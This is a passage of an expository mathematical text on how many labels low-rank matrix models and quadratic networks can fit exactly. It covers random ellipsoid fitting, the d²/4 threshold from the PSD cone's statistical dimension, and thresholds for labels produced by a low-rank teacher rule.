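A graph without cycles on d1+d2 points has at most d1+d2−1 lines, which is again the number of degrees of freedom. The model reaches the count only if the observed entries connect all the rows and columns without a cycle. The completion is then also unique for non-zero labels, since a rank-one completion is unique exactly when the graph is connected, as *Geometry of low nonnegative rank matrix completion* (2026) recalls. The same paper proves that if the labels are non-negative and a rank-one completion exists, then a non-negative one also exists, because we can replace every u_i and v_j by its absolute value.

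A rank-one model can fit fewer observations when they are placed at random than when they are well placed. In a large d×d matrix, the graph almost certainly contains a cycle once the number of random observations is noticeably above d. The model then can't fit them all exactly, even though there are only about half as many observations as its 2d−1 degrees of freedom.

For higher ranks, a procedure used by Bernstein, Blekherman and Sinn gives a sufficient condition. It repeatedly deletes a row or column that has at most r observed entries in what remains of the matrix. If this removes the whole matrix, real matrices of rank r can fit almost all labels on the pattern. This works because the rows and columns can be added back in reverse order, and a generic set of r or fewer known entries in a new column always agrees with some combination of r existing independent columns. For r = 1, the procedure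 removes the whole matrix exactly when the graph has no cycles.

The procedure also shows that no typical rank exceeds 2r−1, which improves the bound of 2r on the real completion rank. If the generic rank is r, there are at most r(d1+d2−r) observed entries, so some row or column has fewer than 2r of them. This remains true after each deletion, so deleting rows and columns with at most 2r−1 entries eventually removes the whole matrix, which gives the bound.

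For every rank r, some patterns reach the count exactly. One is a cross of r complete rows and r complete columns, which contains r(d1+d2−r) entries. If the r×r block where they meet is invertible, the cross determines the rest of the matrix by the formula CA⁻¹B from the previous section. Gesmundo, Grosdos and Uschmajew (2025), in *Identifiability through special linear measurements*, discuss this construction, which numerical analysts call cross approximation. The formula uses only real arithmetic, so real rank-r matrices fit almost all labels on a cross.

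### Vector outputs

The count also goes wrong if each sample has a whole vector as its label. Let M be a d×d matrix of rank at most r that must map each of N input vectors to a given output vector. With the inputs as the columns of X and the outputs as the columns of Y, the condition is

MX = Y.

Each sample contributes d equations. For d = 100 and r = 10, the model has 10·190 = 1,900 degrees of freedom, so the count suggests that it can fit 1,900/100 = 19 samples.

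The correct number is 10. An exact fit requires Y = MX, and the rank of a product is at most the rank of either factor, so rank(Y) ≤ rank(M) ≤ r = 10. Eleven random output vectors have rank 11, so no M of rank 10 can fit them. M can fit ten samples if their inputs are linearly independent, because M = YX⁺, where X⁺X = I, has rank at most 10 and gives MX = Y.

Fitting ten samples satisfies 1,000 equations and leaves the model with 900 degrees of freedom. These determine what M does to inputs outside the span of the first ten, but they cannot change its column space, because the first ten outputs already determine it. M therefore maps the eleventh input to a combination of the first ten outputs, and an arbitrary eleventh output is almost never such a combination.

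If the inputs are standard basis vectors, each sample gives one complete column of M, and eleven complete columns contain a fully observed 11×11 block. In this case the vector-output obstruction is the same as the block obstruction, and a change of basis extends it to other linearly independent inputs.

A rank-r linear map from d2 inputs to d1 outputs, with r below both, can fit only r arbitrary samples exactly. Dividing its degrees of freedom by the number of outputs gives a higher estimate, r(d1+d2−r)/d1. For square matrices this is less than twice the true number, but the ratio grows with the number of inputs. For example, a rank-10 map from 10,000 inputs to 100 outputs has 100,900 degrees of freedom, which gives an estimate of 1,009 samples, but it can fit only 10 arbitrary ones.

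### When counting is safe

One can decide whether the count applies to a particular dataset by choosing the factors U and V at random and computing the rank of the Jacobian of the n outputs with respect to the entries of U and V. If the rank is below n, the model can fit almost no label vector, whatever D is. If the rank is n, a model with complex matrices can fit almost every label vector, and one with real matrices can fit at least every label vector in some ball. One random choice is enough, because the Jacobian has its largest possible rank at almost every point. Breiding, Gesmundo and colleagues illustrate the test on 2×3 matrices of rank one, which have four degrees of freedom. The Jacobian has rank at most 3 if the four labels are the entries of a 2×2 block, and rank 4 if they are the first row and one entry of the second.

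The test can succeed even when the measurements are not fully random. Gesmundo and colleagues prove that a structured family of measurements behaves like a fully random one if it is a single continuous family defined by polynomial equations and does not lie in a hyperplane, meaning that no non-zero matrix B gives ⟨A, B⟩ = 0 for every A in the family. Rank-one measurements cxᵀ with random c and x meet both conditions. The 100×100 model of rank 10 therefore reaches its full count of 1,900 if each sample has its own random read-out c and a single number as its label.

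Single-entry measurements do not qualify because they form a finite set, not a continuous family. Measurements cxᵀ with the same c for every sample do not qualify either. Their labels depend on M only through the vector Mᵀc, which has d2 entries, so the threshold is d2 at every rank of at least 1. For the 100×100 model, that is 100 labels instead of 1,900. This case arises in a single-output network with a LoRA adapter in front of a fixed linear read-out.

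When the measurements qualify, the doubling argument limits how far the restriction to real numbers can lower the threshold. If n is at most the number of degrees of freedom at rank r/2, real matrices of rank r/2 reach a ball of label vectors, and real matrices of rank r can then fit every label vector. The 100×100 model of rank 10 can therefore fit all label vectors exactly up to n = 975 and almost none beyond 1,900. In between, it can fit at least a positive fraction of them. For scalar labels and measurements of this kind, the naive count thus overestimates the threshold by at most a factor of about two, provided that M can be any real matrix of rank r. The argument does not carry over to positive semidefinite M because it subtracts one matrix from another, and the difference of two positive semidefinite matrices need not be positive semidefinite.

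## Quadratic networks and ellipsoid fitting: why positivity halves the count

The factor-of-two guarantee does not cover quadratic networks, whose matrix S = WᵀW must be positive semidefinite. The precise effect of this constraint on the interpolation threshold comes from a problem in random geometry, that of determining when an ellipsoid can pass through a set of random points.

### An ellipsoid is a quadratic network with constant labels

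Draw n points x_1, …, x_n in d dimensions, with independent standard Gaussian coordinates. The ellipsoid fitting problem asks whether some ellipsoid centred at the origin has all n points on its surface. Every such ellipsoid is the set of x with xᵀSx = d for some PSD matrix S, so the question is whether there is an S with

x_iᵀSx_i = d for i = 1, …, n, and S ⪰ 0,

where S ⪰ 0 means that S is PSD. The eigenvectors of S point along the axes of the ellipsoid, and an eigenvalue λ gives an axis of half-length √(d/λ). A zero eigenvalue gives an infinitely long axis. The surface is then a cylinder, which the problem allows.

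The left-hand side is the output of an uncentred quadratic network, so the ellipsoid exists exactly when such a network of width at least d can output the label d at all n random inputs. The value d is only a convenient scale, because multiplying S by a positive number multiplies every output by that number.

Constant labels may look too easy to test anything. The identity matrix S = I outputs ‖x_i‖², which is d on average but varies from point to point by about √(2d). If we write S = I + Δ, the problem becomes

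x_iᵀΔx_i = d − ‖x_i‖²,

where Δ may have no eigenvalue below −1. For d = 100, the right-hand sides are random numbers of typical size 14. So the network does have to fit random numbers, and the randomness comes from the inputs.

The equations are linear in the d(d+1)/2 free entries of S. If n exceeds that number, almost surely no symmetric matrix satisfies them all. If not, some symmetric matrix does, but it may have negative eigenvalues. A fit always exists for n ≤ d, because the points are then linearly independent and a linear change of coordinates moves them onto the coordinate axes at distance √d from the origin, where the sphere of radius √d passes through them. For d = 100, the threshold therefore lies somewhere between 100 and 5,050 points.

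An example in the plane shows how positivity can fail. With the label 1 instead of d, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) force both diagonal entries of S to be 1, and a third point determines the off-diagonal entry. If the third point is (1, 1), the entry is −1/2, the eigenvalues are 1/2 and 3/2, and the curve is an ellipse. If it is (0.3, 0.3), the entry is about 4.56, one eigenvalue is about −3.56, and the curve is a hyperbola. No centred ellipse can pass through (0.3, 0.3) and the first two points, because the region inside an ellipse is convex and would contain the diamond with corners (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), and (0.3, 0.3) lies strictly inside that diamond.

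### Replacing the inputs by Gaussian matrices

Because we can rescale S, it is enough to find a PSD matrix for which x_iᵀSx_i has the same positive value at every point. Subtracting the trace of S, which doesn't depend on i, gives an equivalent condition: ⟨A_i, S⟩ must be the same for every i, where

A_i = (x_i x_iᵀ − I)/√d

are the measurement matrices of the centred quadratic network. This condition consists of n − 1 linear equations with zero right-hand sides, ⟨A_i − A_n, S⟩ = 0. Their solutions form a subspace of codimension n − 1 in the space of symmetric matrices, meaning that its dimension is n − 1 less than d(d+1)/2. The ellipsoid exists if this subspace contains a PSD matrix other than zero.

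The PSD matrices form a cone, a set that contains every positive multiple of each of its members. Mathematicians know when a subspace meets a cone if the subspace is equally likely to point in any direction. Here it isn't, because each A_i is a rank-one matrix minus a multiple of the identity. The standard heuristic is to replace each A_i by a symmetric Gaussian matrix G_i with the same mean and covariance. The A_i have mean zero, and for any symmetric matrices B and C,

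E[⟨A_i, B⟩⟨A_i, C⟩] = (2/d)⟨B, C⟩.

A Gaussian matrix has this covariance if its entries on and above the diagonal are independent, with variance 2/d on the diagonal and 1/d elsewhere. The variance of ⟨G_i, B⟩ depends only on the Frobenius norm of B, so the subspace of solutions is now uniformly oriented.

The central limit theorem makes the replacement plausible. If S has eigenvalues λ_j, then

⟨A_i, S⟩ = (1/√d) Σ_j λ_j(z_j² − 1),

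where the z_j are independent standard Gaussian numbers. If many eigenvalues have similar sizes, this is a sum of many small independent terms and is close to Gaussian, like ⟨G_i, S⟩. If one eigenvalue dominates, the sum is close to a multiple of z² − 1, which is skewed and far from Gaussian. This exception turned out to be one of the main obstacles to a proof. The general principle, that a threshold stays the same when Gaussian data with matching mean and covariance replace the original data, is called universality.

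### The statistical dimension of the PSD cone

The statistical dimension of a closed convex cone C is

δ(C) = E‖Π_C(Z)‖²,

where Z is a standard Gaussian vector in the surrounding space and Π_C(Z) is the point of C nearest to Z. If C is a k-dimensional subspace, the projection keeps k independent coordinates of Z, each with an average square of 1, so δ(C) = k. The statistical dimension thus extends ordinary dimension to cones. In high dimensions, a uniformly oriented subspace of codimension n almost certainly meets the cone away from the origin if n is noticeably below δ(C), and almost certainly misses it if n is noticeably above.

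Projecting onto the quadrant of the plane where both coordinates are non-negative sets negative coordinates to zero. This removes half of the squared length on average, so the quadrant has statistical dimension 1, compared with 2 for the whole plane. A random line through the origin has codimension 1 and passes through the quadrant with probability 1/2.

For the PSD cone the calculation is almost the same, and Misiakiewicz and Wen (2026), in *The sharp SAT/UNSAT phase transition in random ellipsoid fitting*, give it in full:

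1. Let Z be a standard Gaussian symmetric matrix. The PSD matrix nearest to Z has the same eigenvectors, with the negative eigenvalues replaced by zero. Call it Z₊, and write Z = Z₊ − Z₋, where Z₋ collects the negative eigenvalues with their signs reversed.
2. Z₊ and Z₋ act on perpendicular eigenvectors, so ‖Z‖² = ‖Z₊‖² + ‖Z₋‖².
3. Z and −Z have the same distribution, and changing the sign of Z swaps Z₊ and Z₋. The two therefore have the same average squared length.
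4. The average of ‖Z‖² is the dimension of the space, d(d+1)/2, and Z₊ gets half of it:

δ = E‖Z₊‖² = d(d+1)/4.

The predicted threshold is therefore d²/4 to leading order, half the number of degrees of freedom. For d = 100, it is about 2,500 points instead of 5,050.

Gordon's inequality, a comparison theorem for Gaussian matrices, explains why the length of a projection determines whether the equations have a solution. When the Gaussian measurements are scaled to unit variance, the vector of n outputs for a fixed S of unit length has length about √n. Choosing S after seeing the measurements can shorten this vector by at most about the largest value of ⟨Z, S⟩ over PSD matrices S of unit length. This maximum is ‖Z₊‖, which is about d/2, and is attained at S = Z₊/‖Z₊‖. If √n > d/2, no PSD matrix of unit length can make all the outputs zero.

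In the Gaussian model, the threshold is d²/4 for arbitrary labels as well as constant ones. Rotating the vector of n outputs leaves the distribution of the Gaussian measurements unchanged, so the probability that the model can reach a given label vector depends only on that vector's length. Multiplying S by a positive number changes the length freely, so every non-zero label vector is equally likely to be reachable. The ellipsoid problem leaves the common output level free, which removes one equation and has no effect at this scale. If the Gaussian replacement is also valid for random labels, a centred quadratic network of width d or more can fit only half as many labels as it has degrees of freedom.

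### The conjecture and the partial results

Saunderson, Chandrasekaran, Parrilo and Willsky introduced the ellipsoid problem in papers from 2011 to 2013 while studying minimum trace factor analysis, a convex method that splits a matrix into a diagonal part and a low-rank PSD part. For a random low-rank part of rank r in N dimensions, the probability that the method succeeds equals the probability that an ellipsoid fits N Gaussian points in N − r dimensions. A threshold of d²/4 therefore means the method works when N − r is above 2√N. With N = 10,000, it can recover ranks up to about 9,800.

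A computer can efficiently decide whether a fit exists for given points, because the problem is a semidefinite program, a linear problem with a positivity constraint on a matrix. Numerical experiments and the Gaussian argument both suggested a threshold of d²/4 points, and Saunderson and co-authors conjectured a sharp transition there.

For more than a decade, most proofs that a fit exists chose one symmetric solution of the linear equations and showed that it has no negative eigenvalue. Saunderson and co-authors reached d^{6/5−ε} points this way, for any ε > 0. In 2020, Ghosh and co-authors reached d^{3/2−ε} as a by-product of work on the limits of convex relaxations. *Near-optimal fitting of ellipsoids to random points* (Potechin, Turner and colleagues, 2022) came within a power of log d of the conjectured threshold, and Kane and Diakonikolas obtained cd²/log⁴ d for a small constant c.

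In July 2023, three groups independently removed the logarithms and reached cd². One of the three proofs, by Tulsiani and Wu (2023) in *Ellipsoid fitting up to constant via empirical covariance estimation*, relies on how close the sample covariance of Gaussian points is to the identity. The constant c was tiny. De la Cerda, Potechin and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Phase Transition for Ellipsoid Fitting*, estimate that one of the three proofs would safely give c = 1/1000, which improves on the easy case n ≤ d only when d exceeds 1,000.

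When Bandeira, Kireeva and colleagues (2025) listed the conjecture among their open problems in *Randomstrasse101*, the best proof that no fit exists still required n > d(d+1)/2. They called that argument "silly" because it ignores positivity.

Maillard and Kunisky (2023), in *Fitting an ellipsoid to random points*, used the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, to compute the typical logarithm of the volume of the set of fitting matrices. The method obtains an average logarithm by averaging whole-number powers of the volume and extrapolating to the power zero. The points enter the calculation only through sums to which the central limit theorem applies, so the result agrees with that of the Gaussian version. The volume shrinks to zero as n/d² approaches 1/4.

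The same method predicts the sample size up to which each explicit solution stays positive semidefinite. The candidates below all satisfy the linear equations, and each minimises a different measure of size.

| What the candidate S minimises | Predicted n/d² at which it stops being PSD |
|---|---|
| Sum of squared entries of S | 1/10 |
| Sum of squared entries of S − I | 1/10 |
| Largest absolute eigenvalue of S − I | about 0.19 |
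| Sum of absolute eigenvalues of S (the nuclear norm) | 1/4 |

Earlier simulations suggested that the first candidate fails at about 1/17, an estimate Maillard and Kunisky attribute to the small dimensions simulated. The older proofs could not have reached 1/4, even with the best possible constants, because they rely on candidates that fail well below it.

The nuclear norm does better because minimising it favours PSD solutions whenever they exist. The equations almost fix the trace of any reasonable solution at d, and the nuclear norm equals the trace for a PSD matrix but exceeds it for a matrix with negative eigenvalues.

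### Why half of the axes diverge

Maillard and Kunisky also predicted the shape of the ellipsoid. As n/d² approaches 1/4 from below, the set of fitting matrices shrinks towards a single matrix. Half of its eigenvalues are zero, and the others follow a quarter-circle distribution between 0 and 3π/2 ≈ 4.71. The average of all the eigenvalues, including the zeros, is 1. In simulations with d = 100 and n/d² = 0.24, about 52% of the eigenvalues were within 0.001 of zero.

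An axis has half-length √(d/λ), so half of the axes extend to infinity and the ellipsoid becomes a cylinder that is unbounded in d/2 directions. The shortest axis stays finite, and its half-length is about 0.46 times the radius of the sphere that the ellipsoid replaces.

The calculation with Gordon's inequality shows where the zeros come from. The PSD matrix that comes closest to satisfying all the equations is a multiple of Z₊, the positive part of a random symmetric matrix Z. In high dimensions, the eigenvalues of Z follow a semicircle distribution symmetric about zero, so half of them are negative and become zero in Z₊. As Koehler and Sohn (2026) point out in *Universality and sharp thresholds for ellipsoid fitting*, rescaling Z₊ so that its eigenvalues, including the zeros, average 1 gives the quarter circle with endpoint 3π/2.

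In the replica calculation, the eigenvalues near the threshold follow a semicircle with all negative values set to zero, and the remaining equations fix the semicircle's centre at zero. By the symmetry between Z and −Z, the positive part of Z has on average half of the squared length, which explains the threshold, and half of the eigenvalues, which explains the shape.

The divergence appears only in the limit. Misiakiewicz and Wen prove that for any fixed ratio n/d² below 1/4, some fit has all its axes within a constant factor of the sphere's, but their theorem doesn't describe a typical fit.

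The solution at the threshold has rank d/2, so it belongs to the set of PSD matrices that a quadratic network of width d/2 can represent. Even this smaller set has about 3d²/8 degrees of freedom, one and a half times the number of points that a full-width network can fit.

### From approximate fits to exact ones

Bandeira and Maillard (2023), in *Exact threshold for approximate ellipsoid fitting of random points*, made the Gaussian replacement rigorous for approximate fits. They gradually changed the measurements from A_i to G_i and showed that the smallest average error stays the same to leading order, as long as the eigenvalues of S remain below a fixed bound.

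The sphere S = I already fits the points with a relative error of about 1/√d, so an approximate fit is interesting only if its error is much smaller. Bandeira and Maillard proved that ellipsoids can reduce the sphere's error by an arbitrarily large constant factor when n/d² < 1/4. They also proved that when n/d² > 1/4, ellipsoids whose shortest axis is bounded away from zero cannot do this.

Two gaps remained. Below the threshold, the error had been shown to get arbitrarily small but not to reach zero. Above it, a fit might still exist if a few eigenvalues were enormous, making the corresponding axes of the ellipsoid extremely short.

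Small average error does not guarantee an exact fit. Koehler and Sohn give an example in which a random vector is zero with probability 2/(d+2) and otherwise lies in a random direction at distance √(d+2) from the origin. Its mean, covariance and fourth moments match those of a Gaussian vector. With n = αd² points, about 2αd of them are zero, and at those points xᵀSx = 0 for every S, so no ellipsoid fits. The zero vectors are a vanishing fraction of the data and hardly affect the average error.

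In August 2026, three groups independently closed both gaps and proved the conjecture, using quite different methods: Misiakiewicz and Wen, de la Cerda and colleagues, and Koehler and Sohn.

Below the threshold, Koehler and Sohn start from an approximate fit R whose eigenvalues all lie between two positive constants. Its average error tends to zero, and its error at any single point is at most (log d)² in the units of ⟨A_i, R⟩. They then look for a small symmetric correction Δ that cancels the errors exactly.

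Let y be the vector of errors that Δ must cancel, ‖y‖ its length and ‖y‖_∞ its largest entry. Koehler and Sohn prove that, with high probability, every such y has a correction Δ whose largest absolute eigenvalue is at most

C(‖y‖/d + (log d)⁴‖y‖_∞/√d)

for some constant C. The bound has to hold for all y at once, because R, and therefore y, depends on the same points as the equations. For the errors of R, the first term goes to zero because n is proportional to d² and the average squared error goes to zero. The second is at most a constant times (log d)⁶/√d, which also goes to zero. In high dimensions Δ is thus too small to make any eigenvalue of R negative, and after rescaling R + Δ is an exact fit.

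Positivity limits only the search for R. The correction Δ doesn't have to be PSD, so this step works up to n/d² = 1/2.

**Above the threshold.** Misiakiewicz and Wen have to rule out matrices with a few very large eigenvalues, for which the central limit theorem fails. They scale S so that its squared eigenvalues sum to 1, then split the eigenvalues at d^{−1/4}. At most √d eigenvalues can exceed this value, because each of them contributes more than 1/√d to the sum. These larger eigenvalues form the head of S, and the rest form the bulk.

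Every eigenvalue in the bulk is small, so the bulk's contribution to each equation is close to Gaussian. Misiakiewicz and Wen replace only this part by a Gaussian matrix and treat the head's contribution as a given offset in each equation. They then use a version of Gordon's inequality to show that, for n/d² > 1/4, the average error stays above a positive constant whatever the bulk is.

The bound must also hold for all possible heads at once. A head has rank at most √d, which gives it about d·√d = d^{3/2} degrees of freedom. A list of about e^{O(d^{3/2})} heads therefore comes close to all of them. The bound fails for each head on the list with probability at most e^{−cd²} for some constant c > 0, so the total probability of failure still goes to zero. Large eigenvalues don't help because a head's degrees of freedom are negligible compared with d²/4 equations. Koehler and Sohn's own proof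 for this side also gives the smallest achievable squared error, which rises continuously from zero as n passes the threshold.

De la Cerda and colleagues construct explicit solutions instead. Below the threshold, they start with a symmetric matrix Q from one of the older constructions and apply the function max(2x, 0) to its eigenvalues, which makes the matrix PSD but introduces small errors in the equations. They adjust Q to compensate, apply the function again, and repeat, and the errors shrink with each round. Like projection onto the PSD cone, the function sets negative eigenvalues to zero. The construction was attractive partly because half the eigenvalues of its solution are zero, as predicted. Above the threshold, a similar iteration produces a certificate that no fit exists.

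### The threshold depends on the inputs

The value 1/4 is for Gaussian inputs. Koehler and Sohn consider points with independent sub-Gaussian coordinates of mean zero and variance one. The coordinates can be discrete and need not have the same distribution, but they must have the same fourth moment μ₄ = E[x_ij⁴]. The threshold depends on the distribution only through μ₄, which is 3 for a Gaussian.

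The fourth moment determines how much the points vary in length. The variance of ‖x‖² is d(μ₄ − 1), so a larger μ₄ moves the points further from the sphere, and Δ has to correct more. In the matching Gaussian model, the diagonal entries of G_i have variance (μ₄ − 1)/d, while the off-diagonal entries have variance 1/d. Unless μ₄ = 3, the subspace of solutions is therefore not uniformly oriented, and the statistical dimension of the PSD cone does not give the threshold directly.

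Koehler and Sohn's formula uses the semicircle distribution on the interval from −√2 to √2. For a cut-off ω, let m(ω) be the average of max(x − ω, 0) over this distribution, and s(ω) the average of its square. With c = (μ₄ − 3)/2, find the ω that satisfies ω = c·m(ω). The threshold is then

n/d² = s(ω) + c·m(ω)².

For Gaussian inputs, c and ω are zero and the threshold is s(0). This is half the distribution's variance, which is 1/2, so the threshold is again 1/4.

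The formula gives a threshold of about 0.33 for coordinates drawn uniformly from an interval, which have μ₄ = 1.8. The threshold is about 0.17 for μ₄ = 6, the value for two-valued coordinates when one value occurs about 13% of the time. It approaches 0 as μ₄ grows and 1/2 as μ₄ falls to 1.

Koehler and Sohn prove that the thresholds for μ₄ and for 1 + 4/(μ₄ − 1) add up to 1/2, as they do for 1.8 and 6. At the Gaussian value μ₄ = 3, both values equal 3, so the threshold must be 1/4.

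Maillard and Kunisky had predicted an equivalent formula for points in uniformly random directions with varying lengths. Their threshold depends only on Var(‖x‖²)/d, which equals μ₄ − 1 in Koehler and Sohn's setting.

The limit of 1/2 is the original count. When the lengths barely vary, the sphere needs only a small correction Δ, so I + Δ stays PSD. Positivity then adds no restriction, and only the number of linear equations matters.

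When μ₄ = 1, every coordinate is +1 or −1, so every point has ‖x‖² = d and the sphere passes through any number of them. The same exception appeared in linear regression, where a model can fit unlimited data if it contains the rule that generated the labels.

With arbitrary labels, ±1 inputs have a finite threshold again. Since x_j² = 1, the diagonal of S affects the output only through its sum:

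xᵀSx = Tr S + 2 Σ_{j<k} S_jk x_j x_k.

The network therefore has at most d(d−1)/2 + 1 effective parameters and, except in rare cases, cannot fit more arbitrary labels than that. The centred network subtracts the trace, so the diagonal has no effect on its output. Adding a large enough multiple of the identity then makes any symmetric matrix PSD without changing the predictions. For these inputs, positivity does not reduce the number of labels that the centred network can fit, whereas for Gaussian inputs it halves that number.

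## Labels produced by a low-rank rule

A centred quadratic network of width d or more can fit about d²/4 random labels, but it can fit any number of labels produced by a rule it can represent. Labels in most datasets follow a rule only approximately, and Erba and colleagues located the threshold for this intermediate case.

Their inputs are standard Gaussian vectors. A second quadratic network with m* = κ*d units, often called the teacher, generates the labels, and Gaussian noise of variance Δ is then added:

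y_i = ⟨A_i, S*⟩ + √Δ ξ_i, with A_i = (x_i x_iᵀ − I)/√d.

Here S* is the rule's PSD matrix, which has rank m* if κ* < 1, and each ξ_i is a standard Gaussian. The trained network has width m ≥ d, so it can represent every PSD matrix, including S*.

Without noise, exact fits never run out, and what changes with n is how many there are. With few samples many PSD matrices fit, and beyond some sample size only S* does. With noise, exact fits stop existing altogether. Erba and colleagues define the threshold as the sample ratio n/d² at which the set of exact fits shrinks to a single matrix, which covers both cases. For a rule with independent random weights and κ* < 1, they find

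n/d² → (1 + 2κ* − κ*²)/4 as Δ → 0, and n/d² → 1/4 as Δ → ∞.

If κ* ≥ 1, the small-noise value is 1/2, which corresponds to all d²/2 degrees of freedom. For d = 100 and κ* = 0.2, the network can fit about 3,400 slightly noisy labels from the rule but only about 2,500 random labels.

### Why a rule makes room for more labels

The small-noise formula follows from the geometry of the PSD cone near S*. If the noise is tiny, we can look for an exact fit S* + M with M small. We choose coordinates in which S* occupies the first m* positions, and split M into an m*×m* block M₁₁, a (d−m*)×(d−m*) block M₂₂, and the off-diagonal block M₁₂.

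S* has positive eigenvalues in the first m* directions, and a small change cannot make them negative, so M₁₁ and M₁₂ are unconstrained to first order. S* is zero in the other directions, so M₂₂ must be PSD. The matrices M that meet this condition form the tangent cone of the PSD cone at S*.

To fit the labels, M has to reproduce the noise: ⟨A_i, M⟩ = √Δ ξ_i for every i. These are random labels again, but positivity now restricts only M₂₂. The free blocks have m*d − m*(m*−1)/2 entries and can absorb that many equations. The equations left over pose the random-label problem of the previous section in dimension d − m*, where the threshold is (d−m*)²/4. Adding the two and dividing by d² gives, to leading order,

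(κ* − κ*²/2) + (1−κ*)²/4 = (1 + 2κ* − κ*²)/4.

The sum is the statistical dimension of the tangent cone. Positivity halves the count only in the directions the rule does not use, so a wider rule has a higher threshold. Erba and colleagues derived the same formula differently, from the equations that describe the trained network in high dimensions.

### Between small and large noise

When the noise is large, M is no longer small compared with S*, and the positive eigenvalues of S* give little protection. The threshold then falls back to the random-label value. For noise levels in between, Erba and colleagues give a pair of equations, which can be rewritten in terms of a noisy copy of the rule, S* + δG. Here G is a symmetric Gaussian matrix with off-diagonal variance 1/d, and Ŝ is the PSD matrix nearest to S* + δG. The noise level δ is the one for which

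E⟨Ŝ, S*⟩/d = Q* + Δ/2,

where Q* is the average squared eigenvalue of S*. The threshold is then

n = E⟨Ŝ, δG⟩ / (2δ²/d).

The denominator is the variance of the noise δG in any one direction, so the right-hand side has the form of a covariance divided by a noise variance. It is the effective degrees of freedom, in the statistical sense, of estimating S* by projecting a noisy copy of it onto the PSD cone. Computing it does not require knowing whether the network interpolates, whereas computing the effective degrees of freedom of the network's own fit does.

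For the simplest rule, S* = I, the eigenvalues of S* + δG follow a semicircle centred at 1, and the noise-free part of the label has variance 2. Even a little noise lowers the threshold noticeably from its noiseless limit of d²/2. The threshold is 0.44d² when the noise variance is 8% of the noise-free variance, 0.35d² when it is 43%, and 0.29d² when it is 165%.

### Recovering the rule before the fit is unique

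If the labels have no noise and n is below the threshold, many PSD matrices besides S* fit them exactly. Training may still find S*, because the weight-decay penalty is proportional to the trace of S. As the penalty's strength shrinks to zero, the trained network approaches the exact fit with the smallest trace, or nuclear norm.

This minimum-norm fit equals S* unless some non-zero M in the tangent cone satisfies all the equations ⟨A_i, M⟩ = 0 without increasing the trace. The condition Tr M ≤ 0 makes the cone smaller, so fewer samples are enough to rule out every such M. To find the statistical dimension of the smaller cone:

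1. Draw a standard Gaussian symmetric matrix Z and subtract τI from it for some τ ≥ 0. This lowers its trace.
2. Keep the free blocks, and replace the block Z₂₂ − τI by its positive part.
3. The average squared length of the result is

m*d − m*(m*−1)/2 + τ²m* + E‖(Z₂₂ − τI)₊‖².

4. The right τ is the one that makes this total smallest, and the minimum is the recovery threshold to leading order.

With τ = 0, the total is the interpolation threshold. A narrow rule has only a few eigenvalues in its first block, so τ²m* is small and a large τ is worthwhile. The largest eigenvalue of Z₂₂ is about √(2d), and setting τ to that value removes the last term. The total is then m*d + 2m*d = 3m*d, the threshold Erba and colleagues find for rules much narrower than d.

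The factor of 3 applies only in the limit of very narrow rules. The table shows the sample ratio n/d² at which each event happens, calculated from their formulas.

| κ* | Degrees of freedom of the rule | Minimum-norm fit recovers the rule | The rule is the only exact fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.255 |
| 0.05 | 0.049 | 0.092 | 0.274 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.158 | 0.298 |
| 0.2 | 0.180 | 0.256 | 0.340 |
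| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.422 | 0.438 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

For d = 1,000 and a rule with 10 units, the minimum-norm fit is correct from about 23,000 samples on, but other exact fits exist until about 255,000. Using the interpolation threshold to estimate how much data the task needs would therefore give a number about eleven times too large.

The fit is already good just below the recovery threshold. In the limit of narrow rules, the test error, as a fraction of the error from always predicting zero, stays at 1 until n = m*d/2. It then falls to 0.89 at m*d samples and 0.31 at 2m*d, and is zero from 3m*d.

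### A conjecture that counted too few samples

In *Optimization and Generalization of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Functions*, Sarao Mannelli, Vanden-Eijnden and Zdeborová (2020) gave an earlier formula for the sample size at which the rule becomes the only exact fit. Their setting also had noise-free labels from a quadratic network and a trained network of width at least d. For a rule with one unit, they proved that other exact fits almost certainly exist up to n = 2d when d is large. Above 2d, the probability that the rule is the only exact fit stays positive.

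For wider rules they offered a counting argument. If S is another exact fit, S − S* can have at most m* negative eigenvalues, because S is PSD and S* has rank m*. Counting the non-zero entries of a suitable block form of such a matrix gave them

n = d(m*+1) − m*(m*+1)/2.

This is the number of degrees of freedom of a PSD matrix of rank m*+1. It agrees with the theorem at m* = 1 to within one sample, and with simulations of gradient descent at d = 4, 8 and 16.

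Erba and colleagues conclude that the conjecture is wrong when m* grows in proportion to d. The conjectured threshold, divided by d², is then κ* − κ*²/2 (the second column of the table), which is lower than their threshold by (1−κ*)²/4. For κ* below about 0.29, the conjectured threshold is also lower than the random-label threshold of 1/4.

A centred network cannot have a threshold below d²/4 samples. If n < d²/4, the results on ellipsoid fitting give a non-zero PSD matrix K with ⟨A_i, K⟩ = 0 for every i. Then S* + K is also PSD and fits every label that S* fits, so S* is not the only exact fit. This holds even for a rule with a single unit. For d = 100, the threshold for such a rule is about 2,500 samples, not the 200 given by the theorem.

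The two results are consistent because Sarao Mannelli and colleagues use uncentred units. In the uncentred case, K would need to satisfy x_iᵀKx_i = 0 for every i. For a PSD matrix, this means Kx_i = 0, so K must be zero once the inputs span the whole space. The centred formula does not give 2d as κ* goes to zero, which Martin and colleagues took as a sign of different regimes for fixed and growing m*. But the argument with K also applies at m* = 1, so centring already explains the difference.

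Centring also changes the threshold for wide rules. If S* + M fits uncentred labels exactly, every x_iᵀMx_i is zero. The average of these terms over many samples is close to the trace of M, so that trace is close to zero and every exact fit has nearly the same trace as S*. The condition that made recovery easier in the centred case therefore holds automatically. For uncentred networks with m* proportional to d, the rule should become the only exact fit at about the recovery threshold in the table's third column. The 2020 formula is too low here as well, giving 0.095 instead of 0.158 at κ* = 0.1.

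The simulations were too small to reveal this. At d = 16 and m* = 4, the conjecture predicts 70 samples and the recovery calculation predicts about 77. At d = 1,000 and m* = 250, they predict about 219,000 and 294,000.

For a rule with one unit (m* = 1), the same calculation would give 3d rather than 2d. The calculation replaces the measurements with Gaussian matrices, which is unreliable when one eigenvalue dominates, so the theorem is more trustworthy in this case. For small fixed m* above 1, the conjecture has been neither proved nor refuted.

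### Networks narrower than the inputs

So far the trained network could represent any PSD matrix. Martin and colleagues allow its width m = κd to be smaller than d, but not smaller than the width of the rule. They study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and add weight decay that they then reduce to zero.

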